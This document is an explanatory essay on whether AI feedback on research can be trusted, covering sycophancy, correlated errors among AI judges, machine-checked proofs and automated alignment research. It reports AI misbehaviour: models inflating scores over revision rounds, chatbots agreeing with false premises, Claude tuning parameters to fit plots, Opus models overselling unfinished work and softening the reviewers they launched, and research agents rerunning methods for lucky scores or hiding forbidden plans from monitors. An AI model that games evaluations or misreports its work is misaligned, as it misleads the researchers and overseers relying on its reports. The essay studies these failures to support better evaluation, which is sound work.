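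AI reviewers agree with each other more than they agree with people. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. Human reviewers disagree a lot too. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.264 between people reviewing the same paper, so the low correlation between AI and human scores doesn't prove that the AI reviewers are wrong. The AI reviewers could agree because they recognize real quality or because they share the same errors. To find out whether the revised papers are better, researchers could have experts compare the versions without telling them which is newer, as Thakkar and colleagues did with reviews.

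### What happened over repeated rounds

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed early on that a model's scores can diverge from the quality of the work. They had a model revise each of 23 college application essays five times, while a second copy of the model, following the same written criteria, scored every version and suggested improvements. Three human raters then scored each essay by those criteria, without seeing the conversation or any other version of that essay.

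With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both the judge and human scores for grammar kept improving. For the other criteria, such as depth and style, human scores levelled off after one round or eventually fell. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but the human scores were also rising by the end.

The score-plus-error model explains only part of this. When a copy of GPT-3.5 was given the essays without the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays had only adapted to fixed biases in GPT-3.5's scoring, that copy should have overrated them too. The inflation therefore seems to have come mostly from the conversation, much like the drift towards approval in long chats. It also shrank when the writer and the judge were given different amounts of the history, and the remaining gap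 was no longer statistically significant.

*Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) tested whether a second round of feedback adds anything to the first. Copies of GPT-4o mini with different roles each listed a paper's limitations. Another copy criticised the lists and sent them back for revision. It also scored them out of 10 for depth, originality, actionability and topic coverage. The table gives each role's average across the four scores.

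| Task | No feedback | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find limitations the authors admit | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Infer limitations from the methods | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Comment as an outside reviewer | 8.0 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Find limitations using cited papers | 7.8 | 8.5 | 8.4 |

The first round of revision raised all four average scores. The second lowered three of them, leaving two slightly below where they started. The exception was the simplest task, which also had the most room for improvement. The exact numbers mean little, because GPT-4o mini is an old, small model and it scored the lists as well as giving the feedback. The declines are still informative, because the model gave the lists lower scores after they were revised in response to its own feedback.

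In a separate test, Al Azher and colleagues compared the limitations listed by the small model Llama 3 8B with those that authors and human reviewers had named. One round of feedback reduced the share of these human-named limitations that the model found from 66.5% to 53.8%. The researchers think the feedback made the model refine its existing points instead of finding new ones. An author could make the same mistake by spending all her time on the objections an assistant raised first.

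Newer studies mostly test related questions and don't repeat Pan and colleagues' comparison with human scores. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite each paper once, using the paper's AI review. Scores from AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points. They attribute this to changes in style, but Hatzel and colleagues object that the rewriting prompt didn't rule out changes beyond style.

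They therefore ran a more controlled version on 984 papers submitted to language-processing conferences. The open model Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper, edited it in response and reviewed it again, for ten rounds. In two settings, it could make only edits that needed no new experiments, such as simplifying or clarifying a passage. In a third, it could also invent evidence. In some scenarios, the overall score rose for 36% of the papers. None of these gains came from new research, though clearer writing can make a paper better. Nearly two thirds of the papers didn't gain, so following a model's advice even for ten rounds often fails to raise the score it gives.

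Current models often gain little from revising their own work. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared people's and language models' first and second attempts at three tasks. People improved on all three, by an average of 4.7% to 17.8%. No language model improved consistently, and on a film-rating task every model in the main comparison got worse. Models from the GPT-5 series followed the same pattern. *RLPE* (2026) had models write instructions for a second model and used the second model's test results to measure how well the instructions worked. When the models revised their own instructions after seeing the second model's work, almost all gained less than 3 points on every benchmark. These results come from single revisions, so they don't show what happens over many rounds.

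A judge can fail badly when a writer adapts to it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model learned through training to produce answers that an LLM judge without an answer key would accept. The judge approved 71.9% of wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it had to answer the question itself first. The researcher could do something similar by asking an assistant how it would test the effect of clock changes before she shows it her plan. The benefit would probably be smaller, since a research question doesn't have a single correct plan to compare hers with.

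### Comments that an author can reject

Bad criticism can do as much damage as bad praise if the author acts on it. In *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened*, the set theorist Asaf Karagila describes giving ChatGPT 5.2 a proof from his own paper, which had already been accepted for publication, and asking where the mistake was in this "incorrect proof". ChatGPT objected to a step that the proof doesn't contain. When he pointed this out, it agreed but replied that the real mistake was subtler. It then defended the new objection, even when he cited definitions and theorems that contradicted it.

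On another day, Karagila asked about the proof in a temporary chat without suggesting that anything was wrong, and ChatGPT said the proof seemed to hold up. His first question had assumed a mistake, and the chatbot had accepted the assumption, as models often do with false premises. Its persistent criticism may therefore have been a kind of agreement with the user. The later approval isn't strong evidence either, because a model that approves most proofs would have approved this one too. Karagila didn't need either verdict, but a student might have spent weeks trying to repair a correct proof.

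Rejecting ChatGPT's objection took an expert. Google's Gemini made another false objection that was much easier to dismiss, because it reported a mistake in Lemma 3.2 and the paper has no Lemma 3.2. A precise comment can be just as wrong as a vague one, but the author can find out sooner. Thakkar and colleagues applied this idea to their feedback system for reviewers, which had to quote the passage that showed the mistake whenever it claimed that a reviewer had misunderstood a paper.

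Mathematics allows even stricter checks. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a tool that translates a paper's proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and shows the author where the gaps are. The author doesn't have to trust the assistant's opinion of a completed proof, but she still has to check that the translated theorem is the one she meant. No comparable check exists for whether a hypothesis about sleep and test scores is worth pursuing.

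Even an expert can lose time on a chatbot's long argument if finding its error takes more work than solving the problem would have. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Sam Hopkins, who works on similar problems, described having the same kind of multi-round exchange with chatbots. His usually ended with arguments containing hidden errors that took a long time to find, and he had only limited success using a second chatbot as a reviewer. Aaronson, by contrast, received a single formula that he could test quickly.

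### When to stop revising

Several of the successes involved few rounds of feedback. Google's tool and the ICLR system each gave feedback once, and Aaronson needed about half an hour. Schwartz, however, went through 110 drafts. He recommends asking Claude to check again until it finds nothing new, because it tends to stop after finding one error.

The criterion for ending revision may matter more than the number of rounds. Schwartz kept using tests that didn't depend on Claude's opinion of the draft, such as comparisons with simulations and with limits where the answer was already known. Each of the standard checks he asked for revealed new errors. In the automated loops of Pan and colleagues and Al Azher and colleagues, each extra round added only another opinion from the same model. None of these studies randomly assigned human authors to one round or many, so we can't separate the effect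 of extra rounds from that of expert supervision.

The researcher can apply the same distinction to each comment. If the comment is that tests get harder in spring, she can check last year's tests and change her plan if they did. If the comment is that the plan needs a stronger theoretical framework, she can add two paragraphs about sleep and memory, and the assistant's next reply will probably be favorable. But unless those paragraphs change what she measures or compares, the experiment will be no better than before.

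## Which checks are independent of the conversation?

Adding two paragraphs about sleep and memory can meet the assistant's request without improving the researcher's plan. To test the plan, she needs a judgment that wouldn't be wrong for the same reasons as hers. Her options range from rewording her message, which leaves the same model judging the same description, to running an experiment, whose result doesn't depend on any chatbot's opinion.

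The LessWrong post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, by a researcher who writes as eggsyntax, combines several checks in three steps:

1. Give a document describing the idea to a leading model that hasn't seen it, with memory and personalisation off. Decide beforehand how much weight to put on its answer.
2. Turn the idea into a specific, quantitative hypothesis, record what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
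3. If the idea survives, write the shortest and clearest version possible and ask people for feedback.

The post supplies a prompt for the first step. In it, the user asks how valid and novel the project is and whether the maths is correct. The user also says that some people do interesting research with LLMs while others only believe they do, and asks which is true here. eggsyntax calls the prompt imperfect and gives no error rates for it.

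### Presenting the idea as someone else's

An author who hides that an idea is hers removes one clue about which answer she wants. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong opinion. The models adopted the opinion 13.6% more often on average when the prompt stated it in the first person ("I believe") than in the third ("they believe").

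*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. Each was worded as a question, a statement, a belief and a firm conviction, and two LLM judges scored the answers for sycophancy. Questions produced almost none. With the other wordings, sycophancy increased as the user sounded more certain. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only a little, perhaps because it still tells the model what the user thinks. Telling the model not to be sycophantic worked better, and having it turn the statement into a question before answering worked best.

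Crediting an idea to an expert can make a chatbot's assessment of it less reliable. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 open models on factual questions. Accuracy was about 57% when the prompt contained no opinion, 41% when it credited a wrong answer to an expert, and 28% when it introduced a wrong answer with "we think". Someone who has developed a theory with an assistant can easily write "our theory", which is close to the most harmful wording in the study. It seems safest to ask a question without suggesting an answer, such as "Does losing an hour of sleep lower test scores?"

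These studies used short questions, where removing the opinion removes nearly everything the user contributed. A research plan also contains the author's choice of evidence and her arguments, which stay in the text no matter whose name is on it. One commenter on eggsyntax's post uses this trick for finished write-ups but finds it doesn't help in a gradual exchange. Authorship may also matter less than the author's hopes. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), naming high- or low-prestige authors changed neither the scores two models gave papers nor the errors they found.

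### Asking about the opposite claim

Another way to detect agreement is to ask about the opposite claim in the same words. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as which of two names to give a cat, and repeated every question for the other option. Writing "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by an average of 24 points over the plain question, and raised it in 105 of the models. Many newer models agreed less when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" But nearly all models agreed more when "maybe?" replaced "right?", so a model that resists one leading phrase may still be swayed by another.

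The researcher could ask in one session whether lost sleep explains the dip in scores, and in another whether something else does. Suppose the assistant supports true claims 80% of the time and false ones 60% of the time. Its support for her claim has a likelihood ratio of 1.33. If it supports her claim and rejects the opposite claim, the ratio is 0.32 ÷ 0.12, or about 2.7, assuming errors in the two answers are independent. If it supports both, the ratio is 1, so she has learned nothing about which is true.

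The two questions need matching wording. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) pairs "Is it true that" with "Is it false that", because a question with "not" in it can encourage the model to agree. Karagila ran a rough version of this test when he asked ChatGPT about his proof twice. It found mistakes only when he had assumed there were some.

A commenter on eggsyntax's post got a similar reversal with a long text that they hadn't read and that GPT-5 Pro had repeatedly revised. GPT-5 Pro ranked the text above several well-known essays, but when the prompt was about filtering out spam from cranks, the verdict was that a crank had written it.

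Consistent answers can still be wrong. If the model has learned something false about sleep, its answers will support the false claim and contradict the true one, however carefully the author words her questions.

### A fresh session with memory off

A fresh session removes the assistant's earlier praise and the author's replies to its objections. Both can weaken criticism in a long conversation. Stored memory can bring her views back, so eggsyntax recommends a completely new account if possible. Brooks's two Gemini chats are encouraging, since Gemini compared him to Einstein in the first and put his odds near zero in the second. But he also switched from leading language to a neutral hypothetical, so we can't tell how much the new session contributed.

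A fresh session still depends on the model's own judgement. One commenter used fresh accounts to try eggsyntax's prompt on an old essay draft, which argued that ageing extends lifespan and which the commenter called "crank-flavored". Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the draft lavishly, while Claude Opus 4.1 came close to the commenter's own opinion. After trying the prompt on more cases, eggsyntax was already planning to stop recommending Gemini. In the larger test by Ho and colleagues, models with no earlier conversation to influence them approved an average of 74% of flawed proposals.

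The author can also undo the benefit of an independent check. eggsyntax warns against showing a critical answer to the assistant that helped develop the idea, because it will probably explain the criticism away, as ChatGPT did when Brooks told it about his brother's warning. If she keeps opening new sessions until one approves, like resubmitting a paper until someone accepts it, the approval is weak evidence that the idea is good.

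Another commenter objected to deciding in advance how much a verdict should count, and suggested considering the model's arguments instead. eggsyntax replied that people who have been fooled find it easy to dismiss an answer they don't like. Deciding in advance makes sense for an overall verdict, which an author can't check, but she can check specific objections and consider them on their merits.

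### Another company's model

Asking Gemini about an idea developed with ChatGPT is only a partly independent check, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared slightly more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

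Researchers often summarise this overlap as an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had several groups of models choose the better of two answers in the same 400 cases.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
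|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models from different companies shared more of their errors than the three from Google did. Adding weaker models made the group more independent, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than the best three models' vote. Independence alone doesn't make a judge useful, because a judge who guesses at random is also fully independent.

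The effective number describes how precise an average is, so it doesn't directly show how much to update a belief. Suppose 10% of ideas are good, and two assistants each approve half of the good ideas and a tenth of the bad ones. One approval raises an idea's chance of being good from 10% to 36%. If the assistants' errors are independent, a second approval raises it to 74%. If their errors correlate at 0.56, 39% of good ideas and about 6% of bad ones get both approvals, so the second approval raises the chance only to 42%.

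Larger groups have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions.

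Some of the shared errors may be errors in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that when nearly all of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, the question was sometimes flawed. The tests also don't measure whether models share a preference for LLM-written text. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), three different models acting as reviewers all scored LLM-written papers above matched human-written ones. If ChatGPT has polished the author's plan, Gemini may approve it partly because of the prose.

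A second company's model is more useful for finding objections. One model may catch a flaw that the other missed, and the author can check for herself whether the flaw is real, so it matters less that the two models usually agree.

### A literature search

Most existing papers were written by people who had never heard of the researcher's idea, so their findings can't just repeat her description of it. She loses some of this independence if an assistant chooses the papers, because it can select accurate sources that all favour her theory. She can ask it for findings that would count against the theory, search for some herself, and read the papers instead of the assistant's summaries.

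A search is most useful for checking novelty. A commenter on eggsyntax's post recommends asking "Is there prior art here?" instead of "Is this novel?", because an assistant readily calls an idea novel but is less likely to report that a long search found nothing. Another commenter recalled hearing something like the ageing essay's argument at conferences, and a web search quickly found an article on how ageing reduces cancer risk.

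An empty search result is weaker evidence than a match, since earlier authors may have used different terms. It also doesn't suggest that the idea is true, because others may have tested it, found nothing and never published, as often happens with null results.

### A prediction before the experiment

An experiment can show that the researcher and her assistant are both wrong. Suppose she writes down, before seeing any data, that scores will fall by at least two points in the week after the clocks change, compared with schools in a region that doesn't change them. If this would happen 80% of the time when her theory is right and 5% when it is wrong, a successful prediction has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises the theory's probability from 10% to 64%. A vaguer prediction, that scores will be "affected", might come true 80% of the time if she is right and 60% if she is wrong, so its success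 would raise the probability from 10% to only 13%.

Writing the prediction down stops her from deciding afterwards that whatever happened was what she meant. eggsyntax recommends also recording how she will analyse the data.

This check depends on a well-designed study. If schools in one region give harder tests that week, the predicted fall could be common even if sleep has no effect, and the true ratio would be far below 16. An assistant that helped plan the study may have missed this. The assistant can also bias the analysis, as Claude did when it adjusted parameters to make Schwartz's plots match.

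Several commenters found eggsyntax's second step too narrow. Charlie Steiner noted that science also includes observational studies, new equipment, and simpler theories that make the same predictions as existing ones. Another commenter said that "There are 20 people in this classroom" can be new and testable but is worthless to science. eggsyntax accepted much of this but feared that readers who had been fooled would decide they were the exception. That is a good reason to keep the advice simple for someone like Brooks, but it doesn't help a researcher whose theory really can't be tested yet.

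### A machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof without anyone having to trust its author. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The 17-million-line proof was written in Lean, a proof-checking language. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). An outside mathematician's computer checks also confirmed the result, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

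The proof was 17 million lines long, too many for anyone to read in a day. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks each step against fixed rules, so nobody had to ask an assistant whether the proof was right. Claude's confidence in the proof and Alpöge's hopes for it made no difference to the result.

People still have to read the statement that the proof establishes. This is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a particular function, apart from a known set, lie on one line, and mathematicians agreed on the definitions long ago. An informal idea has no agreed formal statement, so someone has to write one, and Lean can't check whether it matches what the author meant.

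Suppose the researcher proves in Lean that if scores in both regions would have followed the same trend without the clock change, then the difference between their score changes measures the effect of the clock change. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but not that real schools satisfy the assumption or that the effect comes from lost sleep. If her assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them. She has to check the assumptions and definitions herself, especially if an assistant wrote them.

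### A human expert

An expert can judge things that Lean and experiments can't, such as whether a formal statement captures the idea or whether the question is worth asking. In the study by Ho and colleagues, human experts separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better than the models did. But one expert's verdict is partly luck. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an experiment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS showing that a paper's outcome can vary significantly with who reviews it.

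An expert who reads only the chatbot's summary, like Brooks's friends, may inherit its errors. The expert may also consult a chatbot. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), reviewers who used an LLM scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. Reviewers who use LLMs may be more generous anyway, so this doesn't prove that the LLM raised the scores. An author can still ask an expert to form an opinion before consulting a chatbot.

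It also matters whether the critic really disagrees. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which one member was assigned to argue for it as a devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led the others to think of more and better solutions, while a devil's advocate tended to make them think of further support for their original view.

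An assistant told to attack an idea resembles a devil's advocate, because the author can discount its criticism as something she asked for. The experiments involved only people, so this is an analogy. They also measured how the rest of the group thought, not whether the dissenter was right. Still, they suggest that an hour with a colleague who thinks the theory is wrong could be more useful than an hour with a friendly colleague playing the critic.

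Experts have little time for strangers' theories, and almost none of the cryptographers Brooks contacted replied. eggsyntax advises authors to describe briefly which tests the idea has passed, explain in one sentence why it matters, and avoid boasting. One commenter suggests showing an expert one or two results and asking what to do next. Another suggests first having a chatbot simulate the expert's reply. This could catch obvious objections before they waste anyone's time, but the simulated expert's approval isn't an independent check because it still comes from a chatbot.

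### Testing the assistant on known plans

Experiments and experts are slow, so the researcher will probably keep asking her assistant for verdicts in the meantime. She can estimate what they are worth by testing it on plans whose quality she already knows. Suppose she collects 20 sound plans and 20 flawed ones and submits each in a fresh session with the same prompt. The assistant approves 18 of the sound plans and 12 of the flawed ones:

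likelihood ratio of an approval = (18 ÷ 20) ÷ (12 ÷ 20) = 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5

If a new plan has a 20% chance of being sound, an approval raises that chance to 27%. A rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25, and lowers the chance from 20% to about 6%.

The ratio for approvals is very uncertain because the test used only forty plans. If the assistant had approved one fewer sound plan and one more flawed plan, the ratio would have been 1.3. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.2, so an approval could barely change the odds that a plan is sound, or it could double them. If the verdicts were unrelated to soundness, about 6% of such tests would still show a gap of six or more approvals between the sound and flawed plans. The ratio for rejections is even less certain, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.0, because there were only ten rejections. With 200 plans of each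 kind and the same approval rates, the interval for approvals would narrow to 1.3 to 1.7.

Even this small test makes a ratio as high as 5 very unlikely, which is useful for someone who has been treating approval as strong evidence. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples with groups of LLM judges to estimate the judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share.

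Finding suitable plans is harder than doing the arithmetic. Famous papers are a poor choice because the model may remember how they turned out. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that recent models can identify who wrote some published papers from their titles. It also warns against treating LLM scores as stable measurements, so the researcher should repeat the test when the model changes.

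Her own old plans are safer if she knows why they succeeded or failed, but she may not have forty. She could plant flaws in sound plans, though these may be easier to spot than real ones. All the plans should be about as detailed and polished as the new one, or the assistant may respond to the writing instead of the design. If she tries ten prompts on the same forty plans and keeps the one with the highest ratio, part of its advantage will be luck, so she needs to test that prompt on new plans.

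## What follows for alignment researchers who use AI in their own work?

Testing an assistant on past plans works only if experts know which of those plans were good, and in alignment research they often can't agree on that. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when the systems don't. Their work ranges from experiments on existing models to arguments about far more capable systems that don't exist yet.

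### Experiments and conceptual work

In an essay on handing alignment research over to AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the field by how people can evaluate the work. Empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science. Researchers might train a model to lie less, for example, and measure whether it does. Conceptual alignment research deals with questions that experiments and formal proofs don't help much to answer, so people have to evaluate it mainly by thinking about it. One such question is whether a system much smarter than its developers would let them correct it.

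This division doesn't depend on how abstract an idea is. The theory of relativity is not conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating empirical research, since people have a good record of doing so in ordinary science. He considers thought without empirical tests a much weaker method, and notes that researchers disagree about which existing alignment work is good.

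Conceptual work is more exposed to false confirmation than empirical work. Suppose researchers show an assistant 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are good, and it approves 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. It approves 90 good proposals and 540 bad ones, so 14% of the approved proposals are good. If the proposals are empirical, the researchers can then test them. If 80% of the good proposals and 5% of the bad ones pass the experiments, 72 good and 27 bad proposals remain, so 73% of those remaining are good. If the proposals are conceptual, no experiment removes the 540 bad ones. The researchers can ask the assistant again, but it will probably repeat most of its mistakes.

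Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. A researcher usually has good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to do honest work, which makes the colleague's conclusions more credible. She has less evidence that an AI is trying to do so, so she has to rely more on her own reading of the text, which may be her only check in conceptual work.

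Experiments don't fully remove the problem. One commenter on the essay looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found two figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds. The commenter believes the shorter figure really measures how fast the messenger drifts out of the gap between the cells. Repeating the experiment would give the same number, so someone has to think of the other explanation first. Carlsmith replied that researchers could then test that explanation, which is why he wouldn't call it conceptual research.

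The same commenter had shown LLMs models of a problem, and the LLMs failed to mention a key conceptual confusion. When an assistant names something missing, the commenter can usually check whether it is right, but he or she can't check "looks good" in the same way. This difference between objections and approvals affects both kinds of research, but an empirical researcher at least has a chance of getting a result that makes no sense, and may then go back to look for the confusion.

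### What researchers say about their own use

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), Abram Demski describes trying to speed up theoretical alignment research with AI and finding it useful only as a sounding board. When he asked for a solution to a technical problem, he would get a plausible proof in which one step assumed the conclusion. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs briefly fooled him. Proofs from OpenAI's o1 looked more convincing, and he took longer to find their flaws. He often stopped reading the answers, so he also missed any praise in them.

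Demski worries that models will become convincing faster than they become correct. For proofs, his fallback is to ask for a version that a computer can check and to count it as a failure if the model can't produce one. That fallback has become much stronger since he wrote. For example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude was written in Lean so that a computer could check it. But a computer can't check whether a formal definition of "goal" captures what alignment researchers mean by the word.

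A commenter objected that it hardly matters whether an AI produces convincing nonsense or admits that it doesn't know, because companies will build dangerous systems either way. Demski answered that an honest "I don't know" would be much better. He may or may not be right about the companies, but he is clearly right about a single author, because false approval raises her confidence in her idea and "I don't know" doesn't.

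Researchers in agent foundations, one of the most theoretical parts of the field, look for precise definitions of things like agency and goals. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a researcher who works with David Lorell said that Lorell tries to hand something to an LLM about once a day. The researcher said the models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts relevant to the problem. Occasionally they combined such facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything novel they were almost always useless, producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

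When asked whether newer models such as Claude Fable had changed this, one person replied that Claude had dramatically sped up coding even before Fable, but little else had changed. According to another reply, the newest models were definitely better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but tests were still under way and it was too early to say more.

These reports come from a few experts who caught the errors. Researchers who missed them would have reported that the assistant was a great help, so the reports can't show how often assistants mislead people in the field. But they do show that an answer an expert finds worthless can persuade someone else.

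In April 2026, another safety researcher gave a broader account, based mainly on running Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models oversold their work, played down problems and sometimes stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on tasks that a program couldn't easily check. Work often seemed to be going well until the researcher found out how little the model had accomplished.

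Asking a separate copy of the model to review the work helped, but the researcher noticed several recurring problems:

- Models that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews.
- Some write-ups persuaded reviewers that a task was complete when it wasn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating.
- Reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly weakly related to real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better.

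The last problem resembles an author keeping whichever version of a plan scores highest, because the judge's errors help decide which version survives. The researcher's tasks were unusually hard, so most users probably see less of this. The researcher gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like these, but expected something similar to persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the answer. Much conceptual alignment research involves tasks of that kind.

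An employee of an AI company replied that current models generally admit their mistakes when asked directly, and the researcher agreed. So an author can ask the assistant which parts of a result it didn't check. This can reveal a step it skipped, but not an error it hasn't recognised, such as the wrong formula in Schwartz's physics paper.

### Automated research with benchmarks

AI can already do useful alignment research when something other than its own opinion decides what works. The best evidence is an Anthropic study from 2026 by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had teams of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The ten included deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking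 its rules. Each agent repeated the same cycle for up to 48 hours:

1. It read a survey of earlier work and a leaderboard of the team's results, chose a method, and described the method in a short paper without results.
2. Monitors checked the code for forbidden shortcuts and compared it with the paper. The system then froze the paper, so the agent couldn't change its story after seeing the results.
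3. The agent trained the target model for about half an hour.
4. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks, whose test questions the agent never saw.

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, closes half the gap. The evaluator then combined the three benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions and takes the cube root. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, its ordinary average is 0.33 but its geometric mean is 0, so an agent couldn't score well by doing well on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

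For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. Models trained with them also did better than the untrained models in almost all of the open-ended audits, in which another AI invents new situations and talks to the model over several turns.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the AI's best method was selected from roughly 150. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the value of testing many ideas than for who had better ideas.

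Many of the agents' ideas were similar. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from an earlier paper. The scores showed which versions worked, but if the agents had ranked the methods by discussing them, this agreement could have looked like evidence that the methods worked.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". An author who opens new sessions until an assistant approves her idea is doing the same thing. Other agents copied the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan, but the only cheating attempt to reach the top three on a leaderboard was a lucky repeat. The unseen benchmark and the audits make such luck less harmful, because a high score that came from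 noise is unlikely to recur there.

The study doesn't show that AI can do conceptual alignment research, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended work that is hard to supervise. Their check on side effects was also coarse. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten behaviours, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them, but the check allowed these drops because they could have been due to chance.

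People also had to choose the benchmarks. When the agents optimised for only one of them, the improvement didn't generalise. Which tests together capture what we mean by deception is partly a conceptual question, and a high score doesn't show that the tests were the right ones.

### Can tested research help with the rest?

Carlsmith argues that success in empirical research would make conceptual research easier to evaluate. Large numbers of automated researchers could compare ways of supervising AI, study how models behave in situations unlike their training, and investigate how to tell what is going on inside them. People could then use the best methods on work they can't test directly.

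Researchers can test whether people judge arguments better after two copies of an assistant have argued opposite sides. They can use questions whose answers they know but the judges don't. They can compare hundreds of versions of the procedure, keep the one that most often leads judges to the right answer, and then use it on an argument about future AI systems.

The last step is the weakest. A debate about physics may go well because the assistants can cite established facts, but there may be few such facts about systems that don't exist yet. The commenter with the nerve-cell example also pointed out that researchers can reward an AI for objections that turn out to be right, but this doesn't tell them how many objections it still misses. Carlsmith answered that other sciences face much the same difficulty, so companies have commercial reasons to solve it. He acknowledges in his essay that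 this is only limited reassurance, since mistakes in other fields may matter less and the solutions may arrive too late for alignment.

Waiting can turn some conceptual claims into empirical ones. A commenter on the April 2026 account pointed out that a strategic memo nobody can evaluate today may be easy to evaluate in six months, once its predictions have come true or failed. An alignment researcher can use this by stating what her argument implies about the next generation of models. Waiting doesn't help with an argument that only concerns a system too dangerous to build as a test.

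### An example: detecting deception

Suppose an alignment researcher wants to detect when a language model lies. Her idea is that a lying model still represents the truth internally, and that she can detect this with a probe, a simple classifier that makes predictions from the numbers inside a model. She develops the idea with an AI assistant over several days.

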